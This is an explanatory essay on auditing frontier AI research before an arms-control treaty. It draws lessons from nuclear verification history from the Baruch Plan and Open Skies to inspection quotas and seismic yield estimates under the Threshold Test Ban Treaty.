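# Auditing frontier AI research before an arms-control agreement

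## What an audit before an agreement is, and what it is supposed to do

An audit before an agreement is an outside examination of research or facilities that takes place before any treaty obliges the host to accept it. Examples include a tour of a weapons laboratory by foreign scientists at its government's invitation, and tests of a company's computer systems by a domestic assessor who publishes findings that foreign governments can read. States have argued about the practice since the atomic proposals of 1946, mostly about whether inspection should come before or after the promise to disarm. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation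 and competition* (2026). Such an exchange is not yet an audit, because neither side examines the other's research or facilities.

Verification, a wider term, means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party does what it has declared or promised. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives it three purposes: to detect violations, to deter them, and to let a compliant state show that it complies. Before a treaty exists, there are no violations to detect or deter. The reason for an early audit must therefore be to build confidence or to rehearse the detection work that a treaty would later require. The audit can also check a voluntary declaration, if the host has made one.

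### Where an audit can fall in the life of a treaty

Governments first negotiate a treaty's text and adopt it, which settles the wording. They usually sign it next. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing a treaty that requires ratification does not bind a state to its terms. It does oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty it has signed. South Africa's foreign ministry defines entry into force as the moment when the treaty becomes legally binding. A state may ratify a treaty and still wait years for it to enter into force if other states must ratify it too.

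In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only with the Senate's consent. Arthur Rynearson, in an interview published by the Senate, reasons that because senators may refuse consent for any reason, they may also attach conditions to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes a procedure that gives them many chances to do either. The president submits the treaty, which goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, and the committee can report it to the full Senate or decline to act. If the committee does nothing, the treaty stays with it from one Congress to the next. If the treaty reaches the floor, senators can amend the text by simple majority and then add reservations or understandings to the resolution of ratification. The final vote needs two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block a treaty when all 100 are there.

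An audit can take place at any point on this path before entry into force, and its timing determines what the results can still change. Before negotiations, an audit can help governments judge whether they could police a deal. During negotiations, it can give the drafters data on which procedures work. After signature, the negotiators have finished, but a legislature may still be undecided, and the results can sway its vote either way. In 1988, for example, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, while two treaties signed in the 1970s were still unratified.

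### Four kinds of audit

In a one-sided invitation, a state opens a site and asks for nothing in return. Suppose rivals suspect a government of building an AI model for cyberattack, and the government invites their scientists to spend a week at the laboratory. The visit is easy to arrange because the rivals expose nothing of their own. But the host chooses the building, the week and the staff who answer questions, so the visitors learn only about that building during that week.

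In a reciprocal trial, each side gives the other access to something comparable, often to test a measurement method. The Joint Verification Experiment is a clear example. Because each side both hosts and visits, each has a reason to keep the rules tolerable and to behave well when visiting.

States can apply treaty rules early only once the treaty has been written. Two states that had signed a limit on large AI projects could begin the treaty's site visits while their legislatures were still debating it. This is called provisional application in international law. According to United Nations guidance on treaties, a state can end provisional application on its own at any time unless the treaty provides otherwise, whereas a state that has ratified must follow the rules on withdrawal. Inspectors would be testing the real procedures, but either government could end the visits if they became awkward.

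A domestic audit of a company involves no foreign inspector. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a close example, in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Anthropic, an American AI company, showed how several organizations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data without revealing the data to each other. This demonstrated a technique and was well short of a full audit. It was also domestic only in the sense that no rival took part, since it involved a British institute and an American company. A fuller version might place an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access to systems and staff, inside the company for months. In either case the rival can only read the published findings, so a Chinese official has to decide whether to believe an assessor whom the company let in and whom an adversary's government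 may have chosen.

### Why research is harder to inspect than missiles

A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds the most capable current general AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI in the United States. The boundary shifts as models improve, which makes the term hard to define in a treaty. Capability research aims to make AI models able to do more. It includes training runs (the large computations that produce a model from data), new algorithms, and the use of AI to build AI.

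Missiles are a useful comparison because states could often monitor them without sending inspectors. A long-range missile is large and has few uses. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* that in the 1970s American and Soviet civilian launch centres, with their rockets standing above ground, looked nothing like the military's buried silos. Each superpower could therefore count much of the other's arsenal by national technical means. These are a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and seismometers, and they need no permission from the state observed. Harack and colleagues note that the superpowers relied on such methods to check their nuclear arms agreements before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

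AI research offers much less to count. Its main inputs are data, algorithms and compute (the hardware and processing used to train and run models), and only compute is bulky. A satellite photograph shows roughly how big a data centre is, but not whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running an ordinary scientific simulation. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, partly because some have already done it and partly because a verification plan that works under this assumption will also work under easier conditions.

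An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build them. But an inspector who studies an algorithm, such as a new training method, closely enough to understand it may learn enough to reproduce it, and cannot unlearn it after the inspection.

It is also difficult to prove an absence. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no equivalent way to show that it lacks the capability or has no team working on it. If it opens ten laboratories, a suspicious rival will ask about an eleventh. Harack and colleagues suggest a partial solution based on the finite stock of chips. If a country has a million chips and auditors can account for how 950,000 were used, a hidden project has at most 50,000 to work with, plus any that the country made or bought in secret. This does not prove that there is no hidden project, but it puts a rough ceiling on the size of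 one. The ceiling is of little help in estimating what such a project could achieve with a better algorithm.

Most capability research is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Because nearly every technology is dual-use, Vaynman and Volpe replace the yes-or-no label with two questions: how easily can an observer tell the military use from the civilian one, and how widely is the technology used across the armed forces and the economy? Inspectors need to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, but close inspection is dangerous when the technology is widespread, because it also shows them much that they didn't come to inspect.

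Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies by how easily their military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and how widely they are used. Arms control had the best prospects for mature long-range missiles, which are easy to distinguish and narrow in use. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb, but it is separate from most other military activity, so states could tolerate intrusive inspections. States almost never reached agreements on technologies that were both hard to distinguish and widespread, including cyber weapons and space systems. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join that group and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable.

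That forecast may be too strong. Harack and colleagues object that it leaves out computing methods that let one party check another's data without seeing it. They think states could use these methods to verify rules on data centres after a few years of serious work. But Harack concedes that confidential computing, the commercial version of these methods now built into some AI chips, might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The disagreement therefore depends on engineering that nobody has yet tested against a great power. It also concerns verifying agreements. An audit before an agreement does not have to meet the standard of proof that a treaty would need, and it may still reassure a rival somewhat.

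### The case that audits reassure, and the case that they do harm

Supporters of early audits start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from restraint but each fears that the other will cheat. Neither will hold back if it can't detect the other's cheating. An audit might help in several ways. It may show that a rival is exercising restraint. It may also let auditors calibrate their methods, which means correcting them against cases with a known answer. For example, auditors could estimate the computing power used in a training run, then see how far off they were when the host reveals the true figure. The two sides' technical staff would also get used to working together before the first treaty inspection.

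Opponents reply that an audit may not show restraint. If it reveals that one developer is well ahead, a rival has reason to speed up its own work or even to attack. Harack and colleagues warn that states may start a preventive war when they expect a major shift in military power against them. They quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a nation close to an overwhelming weapon might have reason to renounce it, if it could, to forestall a desperate first strike. Schelling's point supports both sides, because proof of renunciation could calm a frightened rival, while proof that the weapon is nearly ready could provoke the attack.

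The other objections have less to do with who is ahead. Inspectors may carry off secrets. They may also raise a false alarm, especially where civilian and military work look alike. A third of the Senate plus one can block a treaty, so senators who dislike it need only persuade a few colleagues that one more trial should come first.

West Germany's experience offers support to both camps. In 1967, as Vaynman and Volpe recount from diplomatic records, officials in Bonn feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage against civilian nuclear plants. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. This is decent evidence that a government can expect the same inspectors to reassure a rival and steal secrets for it. It is weaker evidence on whether Moscow was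 reassured, because it shows what Bonn expected Moscow to conclude, not what Moscow concluded.

The talks on anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, produced no agreement. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, partly because ordinary spacecraft could double as weapons, and that the disclosures involved in inspecting them could "create an unacceptable risk". Vaynman and Volpe interpret this as fear of disclosure blocking a deal. The document fits that interpretation, but a government that preferred to keep its options in space would also have had good reason to give the same explanation.

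Neither case involved an audit before an agreement. Where such an audit did take place, the observations below would help decide between the claims.

| Claimed effect | What would count for it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shows restraint | The rival's internal estimates of the threat fall, or it drops a programme that it had justified by that threat | The rival concludes that the host staged the visit, and changes nothing |
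| Calibrates instruments | Errors shrink on cases with known answers, and the treaty adopts the corrected method | The two sides go on disputing the same readings |
| Builds working habits | The same staff and procedures reappear in treaty inspections, with fewer disputes | Negotiators have to start again from nothing |
| Reveals a lead | The rival speeds up, and its records cite what the audit found | The rival already knew, or keeps its earlier pace |
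| Exposes secrets | The rival copies or targets something that only the audit could have shown it | A later damage review finds no loss |
| Produces a false alarm | Auditors report a danger that later evidence disproves, after governments have acted on it | A follow-up visit clears up the doubt in time |
| Gives opponents a reason to delay | They demand an audit, get it, and then demand another | Doubtful legislators vote for the treaty and cite the results |

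These tests are harder to apply than they look, for two reasons. First, governments tend to allow audits when relations are already improving, so a treaty that follows an audit may result more from the improved relations than from the audit. The strongest evidence is a record of someone changing a decision because of what an audit found, and such records are scarce. Second, evidence for one claim is easier to find than evidence for the other. Governments announce ratified treaties, but a state that has stolen a design during an inspection has every reason to keep quiet about it, and the state that lost the design often does too.

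## Inspection first or disarmament first, 1946 to 1963

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The Soviet Union also called for their abolition. For the next three years the two governments argued about whether inspection or the ban should come first.

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether inspection or disarmament should come first, mainly in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states that the General Assembly created in January 1946. The Assembly told the Commission to propose ways, including inspection, to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, and to work in stages, so that success at each stage would create the confidence needed for the next. Both powers had agreed to that wording, but it didn't settle which stage came first.

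### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's choice as American representative, presented the US plan on 14 June 1946. In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after this system was working and governments had agreed on punishments for violators. No state could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment.

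The plan also set an order for releasing information. During the talks, the United States would tell other governments enough to understand its proposals, but further disclosures would wait until the treaty was ratified. Baruch was building on the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a State Department committee and its technical advisers had written that spring. It had also proposed releasing information in stages, beginning during the UN discussions. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, the advisers thought the first releases were safe because they were theoretical and contained almost no manufacturing know-how.

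In the autumn of 1946 the Commission's scientific committee studied whether effective control was technically possible, and found no scientific reason to think it was impossible. This was a technical assessment before an agreement, though not an audit, because the committee worked mostly from reports the United States had chosen to release. The Soviet member objected, with some justification, that its conclusions were "hypothetical and conditional" because the information behind them was incomplete. But the United States would not release more until a treaty had been ratified, and the Soviet Union was unlikely to ratify one based on evidence it considered inadequate.

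American officials had a military reason for wanting control first. As Wu recounts, Vannevar Bush, a scientist on the State Department committee, warned that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the United States gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee, saw the early stages as a test of good faith. If other countries broke the rules in the first stage, the United States would go no further.

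The technical advisers disliked this idea. They were realistic about the Soviet Union, but they thought a plan that expressed distrust would put other countries off. They added a section on stages only because they expected someone else to write a worse one if they refused.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, gave his government's reply five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing ones within three months. A committee would separately study how to make sure states complied. Only the United States had bombs, so it alone would have had to destroy weapons, before anyone had a reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

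In August 1945, Stalin began a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his personal archive. American fears of disarming first were therefore well founded.

Soviet fears about the sequence the Americans proposed were reasonable too. The Acheson-Lilienthal report wanted the new authority to begin by surveying and controlling the world's uranium and thorium. It did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the authority opened, so inspectors could have been mapping Soviet uranium deposits while American factories were still adding to the stockpile. Gromyko told the Security Council in February 1947 that this sequence protected an American monopoly and postponed the ban indefinitely, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 14,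 106th meeting* (1947). He wanted governments to conclude the ban quickly and carry on designing the controls afterwards.

Changing the order of inspection and disarmament would not have removed every Soviet objection. Wu reports that Gromyko called the proposed inspections irreconcilable with national sovereignty and expected international ownership of atomic plants to lead to interference in a country's internal affairs. The Soviet Union would accept periodic visits to declared plants but not permanently stationed inspectors. The Commission's majority complained that the Soviet proposals almost ignored secret plants, which a cheating state would use.

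The Soviet Union changed its stance slightly in late 1946. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that their position looked weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. The following month Stalin approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The Wilson Center's documents show Molotov reacting to American criticism, so the change may have been meant mainly to improve the Soviet Union's public position.

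A better sequence of inspection and disarmament would probably not have produced a treaty. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up his. A recollection that old is weak evidence by itself, but the Soviet crash programme supports it. At the end of December 1946 ten members of the Commission voted for the report that contained Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the Soviet Union's stated reason was that the proposals did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Commission's talks stopped that November.

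### Open Skies

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The proposal, which became known as Open Skies, separated inspection from disarmament, since neither side would have to give up a weapon first. It would have been a reciprocal audit before an agreement, on a scale nobody had tried.

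Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Communist Party leader, rejected the proposed flights at the buffet that evening. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), he said that they would not help disarmament or security and would only let the two countries' intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. The department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Eisenhower telling his advisers a week later that Khrushchev had also considered the plan impractical and mainly propaganda. Khrushchev publicly called the plan an "espionage plot".

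His complaint about intelligence deserves to be taken seriously, because a photograph of an airfield might reassure an American general that the Soviet Union was not preparing an attack, but he could also use it to bomb the airfield. Researchers now call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. The same number of flights would also probably have exposed more Soviet secrets than American ones, since the Soviet Union kept more of its military activity secret.

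American motives gave Khrushchev some grounds for suspicion. *Open Skies*, a later study of the proposal, describes the American aims as testing whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and reducing the secrecy around Soviet military activities. But the plan was hardly espionage in the ordinary sense, since Soviet aircraft would have had the same rights over the United States.

The proposal was also a poor test of whether Moscow was serious. A government preparing a surprise attack would refuse the flights, but a government that only feared one might refuse them too. Eisenhower therefore could not tell from Khrushchev's refusal which kind he faced.

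According to a chronology from the Eisenhower Library, posted online by ICAAD, a human-rights group, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, raised objections in a letter that September. In October the United States tried to improve the offer by proposing to extend the flights to other countries, which would have opened American bases overseas to inspection. The Soviet Union did not accept. The change would have given Soviet pilots more to photograph, but American pilots would still have learned just as much about the Soviet Union.

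### From a technical conference to a dispute over numbers

Attention then moved to a narrower goal, a ban on nuclear tests. Tests seemed easier to monitor than stockpiles because instruments can detect an explosion from far away. But according to the chronology posted by ICAAD, Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, told senators in January 1956 that the United States could not detect every test.

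Underground tests made the problem harder because a distant seismometer may not clearly distinguish a buried explosion from an earthquake. The United States carried out the first underground nuclear test in September 1957, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*.

In April 1958, a week after the Soviet Union announced it was suspending its tests, Eisenhower proposed a technical conference on how to verify a ban. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer, before formal negotiations opened on 31 October. This reversed the approach of 1946, when each government presented a political plan before the Commission's scientists had studied whether control could work.

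The advantage of studying first was that scientists could discuss what a monitoring network would detect without having to settle whether their governments should accept one. But they had little experience of underground explosions. The first underground test had taken place less than seven months before Eisenhower's proposal, so new tests could easily change the estimates on which a treaty would depend. The conference did not end the technical argument. American weapons scientists disputed whether anyone could verify a ban, and the talks continued through 1959 over their objections.

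The two sides came closer in early 1960. Eisenhower suggested reaching a full test ban in phases, and Khrushchev responded well to a modified version. The Arms Control Association thinks they would probably have signed a treaty at a summit in Paris that May, though that forecast is generous given the unresolved verification problems. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. Khrushchev had refused to allow American reconnaissance flights five years earlier, and the United States was making them without permission. The incident wrecked the summit and the United States' best chance so far of a test ban.

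Both countries resumed testing in 1961. When President Kennedy pursued a full ban in 1962 and 1963, the negotiators could not agree on how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit places where instruments had detected something suspicious. An annual quota of these on-site inspections was a compromise between inspecting every suspicious event and inspecting none, but it left the governments to bargain over the number.

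### What a quota of inspections is worth

A simple game-theory model shows why the number matters. A state has *n* occasions to cheat, and an inspector can check *m* of them. The state can cheat at most once. The inspector scores +1 for catching it, −1 for missing it and 0 if it never cheats. The state's score is the opposite. After each occasion, the state knows whether the inspector has used an inspection.

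Take two occasions and one inspection. If the inspector checks the first occasion, a state that has waited can cheat safely on the second, which gives the inspector −1. If the inspector saves the inspection, a state that has waited will be caught if it cheats on the second occasion, so it stays honest and the score is 0. The inspector's scores are therefore:

| | State cheats on the first occasion | State waits |
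| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector checks the first occasion | +1 | −1 |
| Inspector saves the inspection | −1 | 0 |

An inspector who always makes the same choice is easy to beat, so the choice has to be random. Let *p* be the probability of checking the first occasion. If the state cheats on that occasion, the inspector's average score is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If the state waits, the average is −*p*. The inspector does best by making the two averages equal, because the state then gains nothing by choosing one occasion over the other. Setting 2*p* − 1 = −*p* gives *p* = 1/3 and an average score of −1/3.

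The same reasoning works for longer games. Write V(*n*, *m*) for the inspector's average score when both sides play as well as possible. If the state waits, the next round has one fewer occasion and either the same number of inspections or one fewer. Balancing the two choices as before gives:

V(*n*, *m*) = [V(*n* − 1, *m*) + V(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)] / [2 + V(*n* − 1, *m*) − V(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)]

With no inspections the score is −1, because the state can cheat freely. With an inspection for every occasion it is 0, because the state has no reason to cheat. Starting from those two cases, the equation leads to a general formula:

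V(*n*, *m*) = −C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

Here C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. With ten occasions and three inspections, the score is −84/176, or about −0.48. With seven inspections it is −36/968, or about −0.04. Seven inspections are almost as good as ten because the state never knows which occasions the inspector will check. These figures are average scores, not probabilities of undetected cheating.

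The value of a quota also depends on how many events look suspicious. With twenty suspicious events instead of ten, seven inspections give a score of about −0.37. Better seismometers could make a small quota more acceptable by ruling out more earthquakes. A technical dispute about detection could also become a dispute about the quota, even if neither side had changed its political aims.

The model is only an illustration. It assumes that an inspection always catches a cheat and never produces a false alarm. It also scores catching a violation higher for the inspector than seeing the treaty obeyed, though a government that wanted a test ban would presumably prefer obedience. And a state that gets caught might lose far more than it could have gained from one secret test, which would make even a small quota a stronger deterrent than it is in the model.

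The model's most important omission for the talks of 1962 and 1963 is the harm inspections can do to the host. In the model, a state that doesn't plan to cheat loses nothing by accepting ten visits instead of three. But Khrushchev had complained that foreign observers would collect military intelligence under Open Skies, and on-site inspectors might do the same. The model can explain why the United States would want a larger quota, but it can't be used to determine whether the Soviet Union resisted because it meant to cheat or because it feared spies.

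### The treaty of 1963

Negotiators from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 to try again for a full ban on nuclear tests. They disagreed again over on-site inspections and turned to a narrower treaty. On 25 July they initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Such tests were easier to detect from outside a country than underground ones, so the treaty could do without foreign inspectors. Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* attributes Kennedy's decision to settle for this version to Khrushchev's resistance to inspections on Soviet soil.

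Leaving out underground tests also helped the treaty win support in Washington. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, supported it on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-supported weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring. Kennedy assured the Senate's leaders that he would meet these conditions, which helped secure the Senate's approval that September. Both superpowers kept testing underground, and they did not agree to limit the size of those explosions until the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974.

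## Nuclear test limits that were signed but not ratified, 1974 to 1999

On 3 July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limited the yield of underground weapons tests, meaning the energy released, to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT or about ten Hiroshima bombs. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. In the meantime both governments said they were keeping to the limit, but for much of the 1980s the United States said the Soviet Union was probably breaking it.

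### A limit without the data to check it

The negotiators worked quickly. Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation, recalls that it flew to Moscow for a few days of technical talks and stayed for five weeks. Scientists from either side could argue their case at a blackboard during formal meetings. The negotiators left the size of the limit for Nixon and Brezhnev to settle.

Seismology had little to do with the leaders' choice of a 150-kiloton limit. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. The 150-kiloton limit interfered least with the American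 weapons programme, which could no longer carry out very large tests in Nevada because they damaged buildings in Las Vegas.

Neither side had to obey the limit until the spring of 1976, and both used the delay to carry out large tests. Some American explosions were two to seven times the limit. The director of Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, later told the Senate that these tests had supplied enough data to certify warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles. He assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, and about a dozen American ones. The rush weakened the treaty before it took effect, but it also made later measurement errors less dangerous, because a country that already had its high-yield data would gain little from an occasional test at 170 kilotons.

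The official reason for the delay was a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as digging canals. The negotiators could not find a way to tell a canal-digging explosion from a weapons test, since either could produce useful weapons data, so they classified explosions by location. Each government declared its weapons test sites, and any explosion inside them counted as a weapons test, while any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful. The 150-kiloton limit applied to both kinds.

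The negotiators also knew that a distant seismometer gives only a rough estimate of yield. The treaty therefore called for each government to disclose the yields and locations of two past explosions in each geologically distinct part of its test sites, along with details of the surrounding rock. Foreign seismologists could then compare their estimates with the disclosed yields and correct their formulas.

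But the governments were to exchange this data only when they exchanged their documents of ratification. Senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately, yet the United States could not get the data that would have improved its measurements until the Senate acted. Both countries agreed in 1976 to observe the limit anyway. They conducted about 500 underground explosions between then and ratification, without the data exchange that the negotiators had considered essential.

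The governments could have broken this circle. They exchanged the data in June 1988, more than two years before ratification, and might have done so much earlier. American presidents also did little to speed up ratification. Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions to the smaller treaty that would make a complete ban impossible. Ronald Reagan decided in 1982 to renegotiate the verification terms.

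Even if the two sides had exchanged data promptly, the treaty gave neither a way to check the other's figures. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, notes that many experts doubted the value of the data for that reason. A government that wanted to hide large tests could have understated the yields of its calibration explosions, which would have led foreign seismologists to underestimate the yields of its later tests.

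### From a seismogram to a yield

Seismometers all over the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion, so neither side could hide one. But it was hard to tell 150 kilotons from 200 or 300.

Seismologists begin with P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. They calculate a magnitude at each station:

magnitude = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the size in nanometres of the largest swing in the first few seconds, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for the station's distance from the explosion. They then average the results from many stations.

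The second step relates magnitude to yield:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants *a* and *b* come from explosions whose yields are already known. The official American values are classified, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a formula for large explosions at the Nevada test site that makes *a* 3.96 and *b* 0.8. Turning it round, and subtracting the bias from the measured magnitude, gives the yield in kilotons:

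log(yield) = 1.25 × (magnitude − bias) − 4.95

The bias is necessary because Nevada is a poor guide to the Soviet Union. The rock deep under the Nevada site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly, so an explosion there looks bigger from a distance than an identical one in Nevada. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2, and their estimated yield depends heavily on the correction:

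| Bias correction | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

American scientists had seen the problem in one of their own tests. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device, LONGSHOT, on an Alaskan island where the ground absorbs less energy than in Nevada. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield. In Evernden and Marsh's version of the formula, that error corresponds to a bias of about 0.46.

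LONGSHOT showed that the bias could be large, but not how large it was in Kazakhstan. Seismologists had no Soviet yield to work from, so they had to estimate the bias indirectly. Evernden and Marsh compared P waves with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and lose about the same energy in the United States and the Soviet Union. For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected yield estimates from P waves were three to four times higher than those from Rayleigh waves. Assuming a bias of about 0.45 at Semipalatinsk made the two sets of estimates agree. A separate calculation from P-wave travel times also gave 0.45, using arrival times that the Soviet Union had published for decades in its ordinary earthquake bulletins.

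They also checked the figure against what US intelligence knew of Soviet missiles. With a bias of 0.2, the estimated yields of five large explosions at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya were 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. A bias of 0.35 lowered the estimates to 400 to 500 kilotons, about right for missiles the Soviet Union was then deploying. This check is weaker because it assumes Soviet designers tested those warheads at full strength.

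### What a factor of two means

American officials usually described their yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. This meant that if a country set off many explosions of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190.

In 1987, Defense Department witnesses gave Congress a more alarming account, saying that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300, with 95 per cent probability. They mistakenly treated the edge of the range as a likely result. A 300-kiloton explosion has only about one chance in 40 of producing an estimate of 150 or less, and the same chance of producing one of 600 or more.

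A country that cheats can't choose whether the error makes its test look larger or smaller. If it tested at 200 kilotons, about one test in five would produce an estimate at or below the 150-kiloton limit, but five tests in a row would all do so only about once in 3,000 tries, if the errors are independent. One high estimate would not prove a violation, because half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would also produce estimates above the limit. After several tests, though, the average estimate would settle near 200 and reveal the violation.

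The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor of two on similar grounds. They reasoned that the United States would detect a sustained programme above the limit, and that a single undetected test would bring little military advantage. The treaty's negotiators had also recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because even the testing country can't predict a yield exactly.

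Seismologists can reduce random error by combining methods. If *n* methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, and their errors are independent, the combined factor is:

F = K^(1/√n)

If each method has an uncertainty factor of *K* = 2, combining two methods reduces the factor to about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. The obvious methods to combine were those using P waves, Rayleigh waves and Lg waves, the last of which travel through the Earth's upper crust. The monitoring agencies had not formally adopted the combined approach, so policymakers kept hearing that the uncertainty was "a factor of two".

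Combining methods can't remove an error that pushes every estimate the same way. If the bias correction is too large, every Soviet test looks too small, and a government that discovers this can cheat repeatedly without much risk. Calibrating the test sites can reduce this error. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that with calibration and restrictions on where tests took place, seismologists could measure Soviet explosions to within a factor of about 1.3, as they already could in Nevada.

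### A cautious correction and a false alarm

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow firmly rejected the complaints. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that its formula was biased, but recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic evidence supported.

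Evernden and Marsh say that the official correction was 0.2 when evidence at the time supported at least 0.40, and that the government never explained the choice. Van der Vink and Paine attribute it to caution, since the panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet explosion. That was a defensible aim for people whose job was to catch violations. But if the true bias is 0.45 and analysts subtract only 0.2, they would estimate a legal 150-kiloton test at about 308 kilotons. The panel's choice reduced the risk of missing a violation but made it much more likely that the United States would accuse a country that was complying.

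From the early 1980s, American officials repeatedly told Congress that the Soviet Union had committed "likely" violations. In June 1988 a congressional committee asked the director of the US arms control agency to explain the charge. He said the United States aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt but could not yet do so. "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating", he added. He was treating the lack of proof of compliance as evidence of violation.

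Most of the technical evidence suggested that the Soviet Union was not cheating. Scientists at Livermore, a weapons laboratory with no obvious reason to protect the treaty, had found no evidence of violations. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When its analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number exceeded the limit. British seismologists had for years estimated lower Soviet yields because they accounted better for the geology, and Ifft reports that experts eventually accepted the British estimates as more accurate.

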